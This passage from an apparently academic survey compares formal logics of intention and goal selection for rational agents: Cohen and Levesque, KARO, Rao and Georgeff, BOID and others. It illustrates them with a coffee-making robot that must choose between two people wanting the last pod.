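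But suppose no colleague turns up, and the robot is sure throughout that it will brew and that brewing will make a mess. The mess then remains an achievement goal until the robot sees it on the counter, so it is a persistent goal. The robot also believes that its own action will make the mess, so it intends the mess. Rao and Georgeff make the general criticism that, on Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent avoids intending a side effect only if at some point it stops believing that the side effect will follow. On their account, a dental patient who is sure of the pain right up to the treatment intends the pain.

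Creel and colleagues, who defend a revised version of the theory, admit that it avoids side effects "for the wrong reasons". Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack went further in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993), arguing that normal modal operators are unsuitable for intention. They represent each intention separately by the set of worlds in which it is fulfilled, much as neighbourhood semantics does. A larger set, such as all the worlds with a mess, then represents a different intention, which the agent need not have.

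The drip tray example shows another problem. Whether the robot now intends the mess depends on whether a colleague will turn up later. Two robots with the same beliefs and preferences can therefore have different intentions because of something that has not happened yet.

This also undermines a result in Meyer and colleagues' chapter. They add the principle that agents know their own preferences, and conclude that agents therefore know their own intentions. Suppose the robot is sure that it will make coffee, but thinks that a technician may reset it first. A reset would make it lose the goal until someone asked for coffee again. If nobody resets the robot, it intends to make coffee but does not believe that it intends to, because it considers possible a future in which the goal lapses. Agents in this logic know their achievement goals but not always their persistent goals or intentions.

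### When persistence is too strong

Other critics object that the definition makes intentions too hard to drop. *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh 1991) gives the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises he does not want to suffer through the training. He has not reached Mars, and he could still go. The escape clause does not help if it covers only the loss of his original reason, to appear in the history books as a pioneer, because he still has that reason. A modeller could let ψ be "the training is unbearable", but would then have to list in advance every good reason for giving up. KARO has the same difficulty, since Joe cannot drop a plan he knows would achieve one of his goals.

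Singh thinks that relaxing the conditions to let an agent drop an intention that is not worth pursuing leads to the tautology that one should intend something for as long as it is useful to do so. An agent that followed this principle would have to work out at every moment what was best, and would have no use for intentions.

In his own proposal, each commitment has a strength, which the agent sets when it adopts the intention and which ideally equals the benefit it expects. The agent reconsiders only when it has put in much more effort than that or has run out of easy and safe methods. Someone committed to being at the airport by six should try several times to hail a taxi, and perhaps rent a car, but should not hijack a bus. Joe has no easy way to get to Mars, so he may reconsider. This is closer to Bratman's view of stability than a fixed list of conditions is, but it requires the agent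 to assign numbers to its intentions, which neither Cohen and Levesque's theory nor KARO requires.

In 1992, Singh raised a problem with persistent goals. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps an achievement goal for ever. Suppose the robot has a persistent goal that the lift should work, never comes to believe that this is impossible, and is always right when it believes that the lift works. It must eventually drop the goal, and can do so only when it believes that the lift works. So the lift will work, even if the robot does nothing about it.

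Creel and colleagues reply by adding the assumption that agents do not put things off for ever. Under this assumption, an agent that has a persistent goal and never comes to think it impossible will at some point believe that it is carrying out a plan that achieves the goal. This links persistent goals to action again, but the assumption is strong, because a robot that keeps hoping for a working lift may never find out how to repair one.

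### Intending an action as a goal to have done it

Cohen and Levesque's original theory defines intending an action and intending an outcome separately. An agent intends to do α if it has the persistent goal of having done α immediately after believing that it was about to do α. Roughly, an agent intends φ if it has the persistent goal of having done something that brought φ about. This goal includes two conditions on the agent's state just before acting: that it believed it was about to bring φ about, and that it had not chosen that the particular action should fail to do so.

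The belief about the coming action excludes accidents. In the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's example, a man who intends to kill his uncle is so agitated while driving to the uncle's house that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The man did not believe just beforehand that he was about to kill anyone, so he has not done what he intended.

Van Linder and colleagues object to defining an intention to perform an action as the goal of having completed it, which they call a circular "trick". The definition uses only belief, preference, action and time, so it is not strictly circular. But it turns an attitude towards an action into an attitude towards the state of affairs in which the action is over. KARO represents the two attitudes separately, with selections for formulas and an agenda for actions.

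Another of Singh's 1992 criticisms shows that the difference matters. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true. A robot that has just brewed coffee believes it has done so, which means it cannot have the persistent goal of having just brewed coffee and cannot intend to brew again straight away. Creel and colleagues reply that an agent intends an action only for the sake of an outcome. A lumberjack means each stroke of the axe to cut deeper than the last, and someone who rings an alarm twice means the second ring to warn whoever is within earshot at that time. They therefore redefine intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it with a particular outcome.

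With this change, the theory comes close to KARO, where Intend always relates an action to a result. If coffee is already ready, an agent in either logic cannot intend to brew again just to make "coffee is ready" true. The result has to be something new, such as a second pot.

Singh's remaining criticism is that an agent with two intentions must know in advance how to combine the steps of both plans. Creel and colleagues distinguish weak intentions, which don't require a complete plan, from strong ones, where the agent believes it is carrying out the plan now. The robot can then weakly intend both to make coffee and to deliver the post, and work out the order as it goes. KARO has nothing like a weak intention and allows only one commitment at a time, so the robot would need a single plan that covers both errands.

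### Line by line against KARO

| | Cohen and Levesque | KARO (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attitudes | belief and preference | knowledge, wishes, selections and commitments |
| Limits on what an agent can want | it prefers only what it believes may happen | none for wishes; a goal must be implementable |
| "Not yet true" means | the agent believes φ is false | φ is false |
| Source of persistence | the definition of a persistent goal, which concerns the future | a rule against uncommitting, which concerns what the agent knows now |
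| How the agent avoids intending a side effect | its beliefs or preferences change before it reaches the goal | it does not select the side effect |
| What the agent intends | an outcome, or to have done an action | an action as a way to bring about a result |

The third row matters when an agent is mistaken. If a colleague makes coffee while the robot is in another room, coffee stops being a KARO goal at once, but it remains an achievement goal under Cohen and Levesque's definition until the robot finds out.

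Both logics have trouble with an agent that is merely unsure. Suppose the robot thinks that a colleague may have made coffee already. It does not believe that there is no coffee, so coffee is not an achievement goal. In KARO, it does not know that coffee is a goal, so it cannot intend to brew. In both cases it has no reason to go and look. Herzig and Longin, in *C&L intention revisited*, refine the definition of an achievement goal, and Meyer and colleagues report the result:

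AGoal′ φ = Pref F Bel φ ∧ ¬Bel φ

The agent now wants to reach a point where it believes φ, and keeps the goal until it does. The unsure robot has coffee as a goal and can achieve it by checking the kitchen. Herzig and Longin argue that an agent can give up a goal as achieved only if it believes it has achieved it. A general who sends a message and is sure he will never learn whether it arrived cannot have its arrival as a goal in this sense. That seems too strict, since people do send messages without expecting an answer.

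A KARO model shows whether the robot could drop its commitment now, but not whether it will keep its goal. Under the 1997 definitions, when the robot plugs in the machine, coffee drops off its list of selections, so it no longer has the goal. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, it never had a persistent goal of making coffee. Their definition therefore reveals a fault that KARO's rule does not, but the robot cannot use it to decide what to do, because the definition depends on the future.

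Both logics also require the agent itself to bring about the result. Sadek and Philippe Bretier point out that an agent may only need to start something that another agent finishes, as when the robot calls a technician to repair the lift. In their version, the agent prefers a future in which it does some action and φ is true at some time afterwards. This covers the phone call, but also anything else the robot does before the repair, such as brewing coffee, because the formula does not require the action to contribute to φ.

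They also discuss a stronger definition, under which the agent prefers to perform every action that it believes would lead to φ. Herzig and Longin object that someone who intends to go to Paris during a train strike could then be committed to stealing a car. A KARO agent also loosely intends every action that it knows would achieve its goal, but it is committed only to the one it chooses.

### Rao and Georgeff's branching time

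Rao and Georgeff model each possible world as a tree instead of a line, with one past and many futures. The branches at a given moment are the actions open to the agent. If the agent is uncertain about the facts, it considers several trees possible. A robot that cannot see into its water tank has one tree in which brewing leads to coffee and another in which brewing does not. The logic also distinguishes failing at an action from not attempting it, since a failed bank robbery changes the world in a way that staying at home does not.

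A formula about the future is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. BEL, GOAL and INTEND each have an accessibility relation, and each operator applies to a formula when that formula holds in all the trees accessible by its relation. None of the operators is defined in terms of the others. Goals and intentions must each be consistent.

Two conditions connect the three relations. For every tree the agent believes possible, there must be a goal tree with the same facts and some or all of its branches. For every goal tree, there must be an intention tree related to it in the same way, so the agent moves from belief to intention by removing options.

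The basic system has eight axioms. In the first two, φ must not contain "inevitable", except in a negated position or inside one of the three attitude operators:

1. GOAL(φ) → BEL(φ)
2. INTEND(φ) → GOAL(φ)
3. INTEND(does(e)) → does(e): if the agent intends to do a basic action e next, it does e, although it may not succeed.
4. INTEND(φ) → BEL(INTEND(φ))
5. GOAL(φ) → BEL(GOAL(φ))
6. INTEND(φ) → GOAL(INTEND(φ))
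7. done(e) → BEL(done(e)): the agent notices which basic actions have just occurred.
8. INTEND(φ) → inevitable F¬INTEND(φ): the agent gives up every intention sooner or later.

The third axiom makes intention control conduct, which it does not do in KARO. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom rather strict, because an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends. The formula does(e) means that every branch begins with e, so under the axiom a robot that intends to brew next has no branch on which it does anything else next. By the fourth axiom, the robot believes that it has this intention. It also believes the third axiom, so it believes that brewing is inevitable. The branches therefore represent only the options that remain after the agent has decided.

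The eighth axiom cannot hold for every formula. INTEND is a normal operator, so the agent intends every logical truth at every moment and can never give that intention up. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting the axiom to formulas about actions, but only as an option for agents that want to maintain something. The axiom in fact needs a limit that excludes logical truths. Cohen and Levesque avoid the problem because, in their theory, an agent can have an achievement goal only if it believes the goal is false.

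### Why the belief-goal axiom looks reversed

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, Bel φ → Pref φ holds, while in Rao and Georgeff's, GOAL(φ) → BEL(φ) holds. The two principles apply to different kinds of statement, so they only appear to contradict each other.

For Cohen and Levesque, an agent chooses a subset of the futures it considers possible. Belief therefore implies preference, because anything true in every future of the larger set is also true in every future of the subset. If there is a mess in every future a robot considers possible, there is a mess in every future it chooses.

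Rao and Georgeff model choice as cutting branches off a tree. If *some* branch of the cut tree leads to coffee, that remains true when we put the missing branches back. So if every goal tree has a branch that leads to coffee, every tree the robot believes possible has one too. This is why having such a goal implies the corresponding belief. The axiom excludes statements about what is inevitable because the robot may have the goal that coffee inevitably follows without believing that it inevitably will.

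The two logics agree on the main point, that an agent must believe its goals possible. For Cohen and Levesque, a robot that prefers there to be coffee at some time cannot believe that there will never be any. The logics differ on what the agent believes to be unavoidable. Cohen and Levesque's agent must accept all of it as preferred, while Rao and Georgeff's need not, because it may have further goal trees that are not part of any tree it believes possible.

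These further trees solve the problem of the mess. Suppose the robot believes only one tree is possible, in which brewing always leads to coffee and a mess. One goal tree keeps only the branch for brewing. A second, which the robot does not believe possible, has coffee and a clean counter. Coffee is a goal because it is inevitable in both goal trees, but the mess is not a goal because the second tree lacks it. The robot can therefore remain certain of the mess indefinitely without having it as a goal. The same construction works for intentions, and Rao and Georgeff use it to show that a patient may intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain.

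This is essentially what an extra desirable state did for KARO's wish operator, and it has the same weakness. If the modeller leaves out the second tree, the mess is a goal. Logical consequences of goals also remain goals, so a robot with the goal of coffee has the goal of "coffee or the alarm". Rao and Georgeff's claim to avoid every variation of the side-effect problem therefore holds only for side effects that the agent believes will follow, and even then the logic allows the agent not to have the side effect as a goal but doesn't require this.

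The axiom also gives GOAL an unexpected meaning when the formula contains no temporal operators. "Coffee is ready" does not contain "inevitable", so if it is a goal, the robot believes that coffee is ready now. In KARO, by contrast, Goal c implies that coffee is *not* ready. To express the aim of making coffee, Rao and Georgeff have to write GOAL(inevitable Fc).

Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it, but can be rational to intend it without believing that one will. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff grant that Cohen and Levesque model some aspects of the thesis faithfully, whereas their own logic captures only a weak form of it. Its axioms rule out a goal only if the agent believes that no branch leads to it.

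### Three commitment strategies

Because intention is primitive, the basic axioms leave open how long an agent keeps one. Rao and Georgeff add a further axiom for each type of agent. For an agent that intends φ to come about inevitably, the strategies are:

| Type of agent | It keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blindly committed | it believes φ |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is an option |
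| Open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has the option of φ as a goal |

If the coffee machine burns out, a single-minded robot can give up on coffee once it stops believing coffee is possible. An open-minded robot can also give up because it no longer wants any. Rao and Georgeff mention a useful mixture, an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means.

They compare a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true with an agent whose goals are persistent in Cohen and Levesque's sense. But Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe that φ will *never* be true before it gives up, while the single-minded agent need only be in doubt. KARO is closer to Rao and Georgeff here, because a KARO agent can drop a plan once it no longer knows that it is able to carry it out.

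The first two axioms prevent a blindly committed robot from intending coffee once it believes that the machine is beyond repair, although blind commitment should presumably allow this. While the robot intends coffee, coffee must be an option in all its goal trees, and the robot must believe that coffee is an option. The strategy requires the robot to keep its intention until it believes that coffee is ready, so it must also believe until then that coffee is possible. The logic therefore describes a robot that never accepts bad news about the machine, rather than one that accepts the news and keeps its intention anyway. This means that the strategies limit how an agent's beliefs and goals can change, as well as its intentions.

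Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded, and that it does succeed if its beliefs are true. The other two types of agent reach the same result if they keep believing that the option is open, or keep it as a goal, until then. The proofs have the same structure as the one Singh criticised. The agent must eventually drop its intention, and it can do so only by coming to believe that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this weakness, noting that the results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They add a theorem that a single-minded agent comes to believe that it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about the goal while acting.

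### Little Nell

Drew McDermott's Little Nell problem (1982) shows how confidence in a plan can lead an agent to abandon it. A girl called Nell is in mortal danger, and an agent intends to rescue her. The agent is confident its plan will work, so it believes she will be safe. It concludes that it need not do anything and drops the intention, so Nell is not saved.

In a logic with a single future, "Nell will be safe" can look like a settled fact that makes the rescue unnecessary. With branching time, the agent believes she is safe only on the branches where it carries out the rescue. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent keeps its intention as long as it believes her safety is an option and does not yet believe she is safe. It can also infer that it may fail if it stops acting on its intention.

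Cohen and Levesque's logic and KARO get this result by means other than branching time. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a persistent goal ends when the agent believes φ, and believing Fφ is not enough, so an agent that expects Nell to be safe later must keep the goal. KARO cannot express the agent's faulty reasoning because it has no operator for what will happen. Its agent knows that the rescue *would* make Nell safe, and that knowledge helps prevent it from dropping the commitment.

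## What decides which wishes are selected

KARO determines which wishes an agent may select, but not which it should select. Suppose Ann and Ben each want coffee, but the office robot has one coffee pod left and no way to get another. Let *ann* mean "Ann has coffee" and *ben* mean "Ben has coffee". Both people have coffee in every state the robot finds desirable, so it wishes for *ann* and for *ben*. Neither has coffee yet, and the robot can use the pod for either person, so it can select both wishes. If it does, both become goals, although no plan achieves both.

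If the robot knows all this, it intends to serve both people, but its agenda can hold only one commitment, so it has to choose. KARO gives it no basis for the choice. The wish operator does not rank the states in which exactly one person has coffee, because none of them is desirable.

Changing the desirable states does not help much. If they are the states in which exactly one person has coffee, the robot wishes only for "Ann or Ben has coffee", as with the two sandwiches, and could fulfil that wish by serving either person. If Ann has coffee in all of them and Ben in only some, the robot wishes for *ann* alone. That puts Ann first, but the robot can no longer select Ben's coffee, which would be wrong once someone brought more pods.

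Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg observe that traditional models of belief, desire and intention usually include either desires or goals but not both, and so pay little attention to how goals arise from desires. KARO includes both but leaves open which wishes are selected as goals. Three other accounts describe a procedure for selecting them.

### A priority among attitudes

Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, describe a design for agent programs called BOID, after the initials of its four components. Each component contains if-then rules, such as the belief that if it rains, the streets are wet. The inputs are the agent's observations, the rules and an order of priority. As Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, set it out, the core procedure has four steps:

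1. Start with the set of observations.
2. Find the rules whose "if" part follows from the set and whose "then" part does not contradict it.
3. Apply one with the highest priority, adding its "then" part to the set.
4. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

The output is one or more sets of formulas, called extensions. Each extension contains a possible combination of goals for a separate planning component.

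Beliefs always have the highest priority, so the agent does not pursue what it is sure will not happen. Obligations, intentions and desires can follow in any of six orders. A "social" agent ranks obligations above desires, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse. A "stable" agent ranks existing intentions above both, which has an effect similar to Bratman's filter of admissibility.

In the coffee-pod case, the robot desires *ann* and desires *ben*, and believes that if one person has coffee, the other does not. If the procedure applies the desire for Ann's coffee first, the belief implies that Ben has none, which blocks the desire for Ben's coffee. If it starts with Ben, the reverse happens, so there are two extensions, one in which Ann has coffee and one in which Ben does.

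BOID also rules out the combination that KARO permits. Broersen and colleagues discuss an abstract example with almost the same structure, and their test for wishful thinking excludes the outcome in which the agent fulfils both desires. The test compares an outcome with what the agent would expect if it lacked one of the desires. Without the desire for Ann's coffee, the robot would expect Ben to have coffee and would conclude from its beliefs that Ann had none. Adding the desire should not block that conclusion, but the outcome in which both people have coffee would require it to.

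The order of priority can settle the choice when an obligation or an earlier intention is involved. Suppose Ann is a visitor and an office rule obliges the robot to serve visitors first. A social robot applies the obligation before its desires, so it has only one extension, in which Ann has coffee. A selfish robot applies its desires first and still has two extensions. If a stable robot already intends to serve Ben, Ben gets the coffee even though Ann is a visitor.

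A priority among components cannot decide between two desires. The designer can give each rule its own priority and put Ann's coffee above Ben's, but Pandžić and colleagues object that this leaves the reason for the ranking implicit. In their example, an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across a drowning child. BOID gives the right result if the designer ranks the obligation to help above the obligation to meet the friend, but the program does not record why the obligation to help ranks higher.

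The revised version adds rules that lead from a purpose to an action, such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet the friend". The designer ranks the purposes, and the ranking determines which action is chosen. For the coffee robot, the purposes might be welcoming visitors and thanking Ben for repairing the lift. This makes the choice easier to explain, but someone still has to decide which purpose matters more.

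Each independent conflict left unresolved doubles the number of extensions, so ten such conflicts produce 1,024, and something outside the procedure has to choose among them.

### Ranked lists of acceptable outcomes

*The rationale behind the concept of goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) starts from ranked lists of what an agent would accept. In its main example, Alice would most like to spend Saturday afternoon visiting John, then visiting her parents, then watching a film at home. All three options are desires, and the top one, visiting John, is her goal.

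Alice's intention is the first item that her beliefs do not rule out. If she learns that John is away, she intends to visit her parents, although visiting John is still her goal. If John is instead at home serving a sentence that bars visitors, she intends to visit him, but her "social intention", which must also comply with the norms that apply to her, is to visit her parents.

This procedure takes as input facts, rules for beliefs and obligations, the ranked lists, and a statement of which rules or lists prevail when they conflict. It outputs the formulas that count as desires, goals, intentions and social intentions. Here an intention need not be a goal, whereas in KARO an agent can intend an action only as a way to achieve one of its goals.

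For the coffee pod, we can give the robot two lists:

- For Ann: she gets the pod; failing that, she gets tea.
- For Ben: he gets the pod; failing that, he gets tea.

We treat "Ben gets the pod" as the negation of "Ann gets the pod", because the logic detects a conflict only between a formula and its negation. The formal rules then give these results:

| | Neither list prevails | Ann's list prevails | Neither list prevails, but a norm gives Ann the pod |
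|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | the pod and tea for each person | the pod for Ann, tea for each person | the pod and tea for each person |
| Goals | none | the pod for Ann | none |
| Intentions | none | the pod for Ann | none |
| Social intentions | none | the pod for Ann | the pod for Ann, tea for Ben |

The last column seems right for a robot that follows the rules, since the robot gives Ann the coffee and finds something else for Ben. The first column is less satisfactory. The robot leaves the pod unused, since Governatori and colleagues hold that if an agent cannot decide between two conflicting lists, neither yields a preferred outcome. It does not make tea either, because it moves down a list only when a belief or a norm rules out the item above.

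This also causes a problem in the middle column. In their informal explanation, when one list prevails over another, the next item on the losing list becomes a goal, so tea for Ben should be a goal. Under the formal conditions, however, tea never becomes a goal, and it becomes an intention only once the robot believes that Ann will get the pod. It is also odd that Ben's coffee stops being a desire as soon as Ann's list prevails. In KARO, the robot could go on wishing for it.

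The logic also allows an agent to intend the side effects of what it intends, a conclusion that most of the theories of intention discussed above try to avoid. A designer can let beliefs carry an attitude from one formula to another, so that if Alice desires to visit John, and normally brings chocolates when she does, she also desires to bring chocolates. With the same setting for intentions, a robot that intends to make coffee and believes that making coffee will make a mess also intends the mess, unless a conflicting rule prevents it. Governatori and colleagues accept this result for the dentist's patient, who they think does intend the pain if it is a necessary part of getting better.

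The procedure is efficient. Its complexity is provably linear, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the theory. The main burden is on the designer, who has to write a ranked list for every situation and decide which lists prevail. Each item on a list must also be a basic fact or the negation of one, so "Ann or Ben has coffee" is not allowed.

### Beliefs that move a goal forward

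In *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (2006), Paglieri and Castelfranchi treat desires and intentions as goals at different stages of processing. A 2007 article with the same title presents the model as an account of how a mere desire becomes a proper intention. The model takes the agent's beliefs as input, and each stage outputs the goals that have passed it.

| Stage | A goal passes if the agent… | Status afterwards |
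|---|---|---|
| Activation | has a belief that activates the goal | active (a desire) |
| Evaluation | does not believe that the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself or is impossible | pursuable |
| Deliberation | does not believe that it costs too much, and either sees no conflict with other goals or prefers none of them to it | chosen |
| Checking | believes that some action would achieve it, and does not believe that it lacks the skill or the right conditions | executive |

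The robot's belief that Ann would like coffee activates one goal, and its belief that Ben would like coffee activates another. Both goals pass evaluation, because the robot does not believe that either person already has coffee, will get it anyway or cannot get it. At the deliberation stage, the robot notices that both goals need the same pod. Paglieri and Castelfranchi call this a conflict of resources and distinguish it from a conflict of aims, where two goals cannot both be true, and from superfluity, where two goals are means to the same end. KARO has no counterpart to superfluity, so a robot that needs one clean cup could have two separate goals, to fetch a cup from the cupboard and to fetch one from the dishwasher.

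Beliefs about value and urgency then determine which goal the robot prefers. Urgency is how soon a goal will expire. If Ben is about to leave and there are two pods, the robot should serve Ben first and Ann afterwards. With only one pod, serving Ben means Ann gets nothing, so the decision should depend mainly on value.

If the robot values both goals equally and neither is more urgent, it prefers neither, so both count as chosen under the definition in the table. The robot can then end up intending to serve both people, as it does in KARO, whereas BOID produces two alternatives in this case and the ranked lists produce nothing. This is a flaw by Paglieri and Castelfranchi's own standards, because they want their theory to explain why an agent's intentions exclude others that conflict with them.

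The model does better than KARO on two problem cases. Daylight can be a goal in KARO, but here it fails at the evaluation stage because the robot believes daylight will come by itself. The second case is the robot that cannot see into its water tank. In this model, a goal fails only if the robot has a belief that counts against it, so a robot that thinks brewing makes coffee and has no reason to suspect an empty tank can try to brew.

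These improvements require a detailed set of beliefs. Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish about a dozen kinds of belief, and they wonder whether some, such as beliefs about value, are really preferences. They also leave open whether the stages always come in the same order. In the coffee pod example, the robot has to know how it would make each coffee before it can tell that both need the same pod, which suggests that the order can vary.

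*Argumentation-based intention formation process* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the order in a formal version of the model, so that the agent looks up its plans during deliberation. Each plan lists the resources it needs. Each of our robot's plans needs a pod and only one is available, so the goals are incompatible. The agent then compares the importance of the goals, which is a number between 0 and 1. If Ann's coffee is rated 0.8 and Ben's 0.6, the robot chooses Ann's.

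The agent also stores the arguments that made each goal pass or fail, so that it can justify its choice later. In the example, robots search a disaster area for injured people, and someone may afterwards ask a robot why it took one person to hospital before another. Saying that the number was higher is not a very good answer, however, and the model does not specify where the numbers come from.

### Goals in agent programs

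Programmers need an agent to remember goals that it cannot pursue yet. In the design by van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a goal is suspended when the agent first adopts it and becomes active when the agent starts to pursue it. The agent uses only active goals to generate plans. It can suspend the goal again if something more important comes up, or drop it.

The coffee robot can therefore adopt both goals, activate Ann's and leave Ben's suspended. After it uses the pod, a failure condition such as "there are no pods left" would make it drop Ben's goal. Without that condition, the goal can stay suspended until someone brings more pods. A suspended goal is more useful here than a KARO goal, which stops being a goal as soon as the agent can no longer achieve it.

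The design allows for a choice between Ann and Ben but does not determine which is chosen. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* criticises a similar framework by Harland and colleagues for relying on an unspecified deliberation function to move goals from one status to another. The paper proposes basing these decisions on the possible runs of the agent's program, which would show whether any run achieves both goals.

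*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks, van der Hoek and Meyer, introduced the programming language GOAL, which deliberately permits conflicting goals. Van der Hoek and Meyer also worked on KARO. A GOAL agent keeps its goals in a database. Each goal must be logically consistent, and the agent must not already believe it to be true, but the agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema at the same time. The database can therefore contain both of the robot's coffee goals.

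In this language, every logical consequence of a goal is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it. A robot with the goal of giving Ann coffee therefore has the goal that Ann has coffee or the alarm is sounding, as it would under the handbook version of KARO. De Boer and colleagues write that their goal operator avoids most of the usual problems with logics of wanting, but it still has this one.

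In other languages, a choice like this may depend on the order in which the programmer listed the options. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) discusses AgentSpeak(L), where a goal can leave details open, such as "serve coffee to someone". If there are several ways to fill in the details, the agent takes the first by default. A robot whose program lists Ann before Ben would serve Ann only because she is listed first.

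Programmers can replace the default with their own function, but then part of the agent's decision-making is outside its program and harder to inspect. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues instead let the programmer write preferences into the agent's beliefs. These preferences apply when all else is equal, like the desires in the logic of Doyle and colleagues, and can have conditions, such as "in a French restaurant, prefer fish to meat". The agent looks for an option that no other option provably beats. If the preferences favour visitors, the robot serves Ann. If they do not distinguish between Ann and Ben, both options remain.

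### KARO's four conditions in the other accounts

| | Wished for | Not yet true | Implementable | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broersen and colleagues | replaced by rules for desires, obligations and intentions | dropped | replaced by a check against beliefs | replaced by an order of priority |
| Governatori and colleagues | replaced by ranked lists | dropped | replaced by a check against beliefs, for intentions only | replaced by the ranking and by which lists prevail |
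| Paglieri and Castelfranchi | replaced by goals that beliefs activate | kept, but as a matter of belief | kept, but as a matter of belief | replaced by beliefs about cost, conflict and preference |
| van Riemsdijk and colleagues | replaced by preferred courses of events | kept for achievement goals, as a matter of belief | replaced by a failure condition | replaced by adopting and activating |
| de Boer and colleagues | dropped | kept, but as a matter of belief | replaced by logical consistency | replaced by a database of goals |

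The condition that a goal is not yet true causes the most trouble. Broersen and colleagues consider an agent that believes a fence is white and wants it to be green. Since beliefs outrank desires, the agent would have to give up on painting the fence. The conflict disappears if the belief is about the present and the desire is about the future, but they leave such cases aside. The coffee robot therefore has to desire that Ann *will* have coffee. Governatori and colleagues even allow an agent to intend something it already knows is true, because it is sure to succeed.

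A ranking can replace selection when there is a reason to prefer one person. When there is no such reason, a sensible robot would just pick someone, as Bratman says people do, but none of the three accounts explains how. KARO's act of selecting could represent this choice, because it does not require a reason. KARO would only need an added rule that prevents the agent from also selecting the other wish.

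One such rule would let the robot select a new wish only if some plan fulfils both that wish and the robot's existing goals, either at the same time or one after another. The robot could then select Ann's coffee or Ben's, and whichever it selected first would exclude the other. But this would make the order of selection too important. If the robot selected Ben's coffee and then learned that Ann was a visitor, it could not undo the selection.
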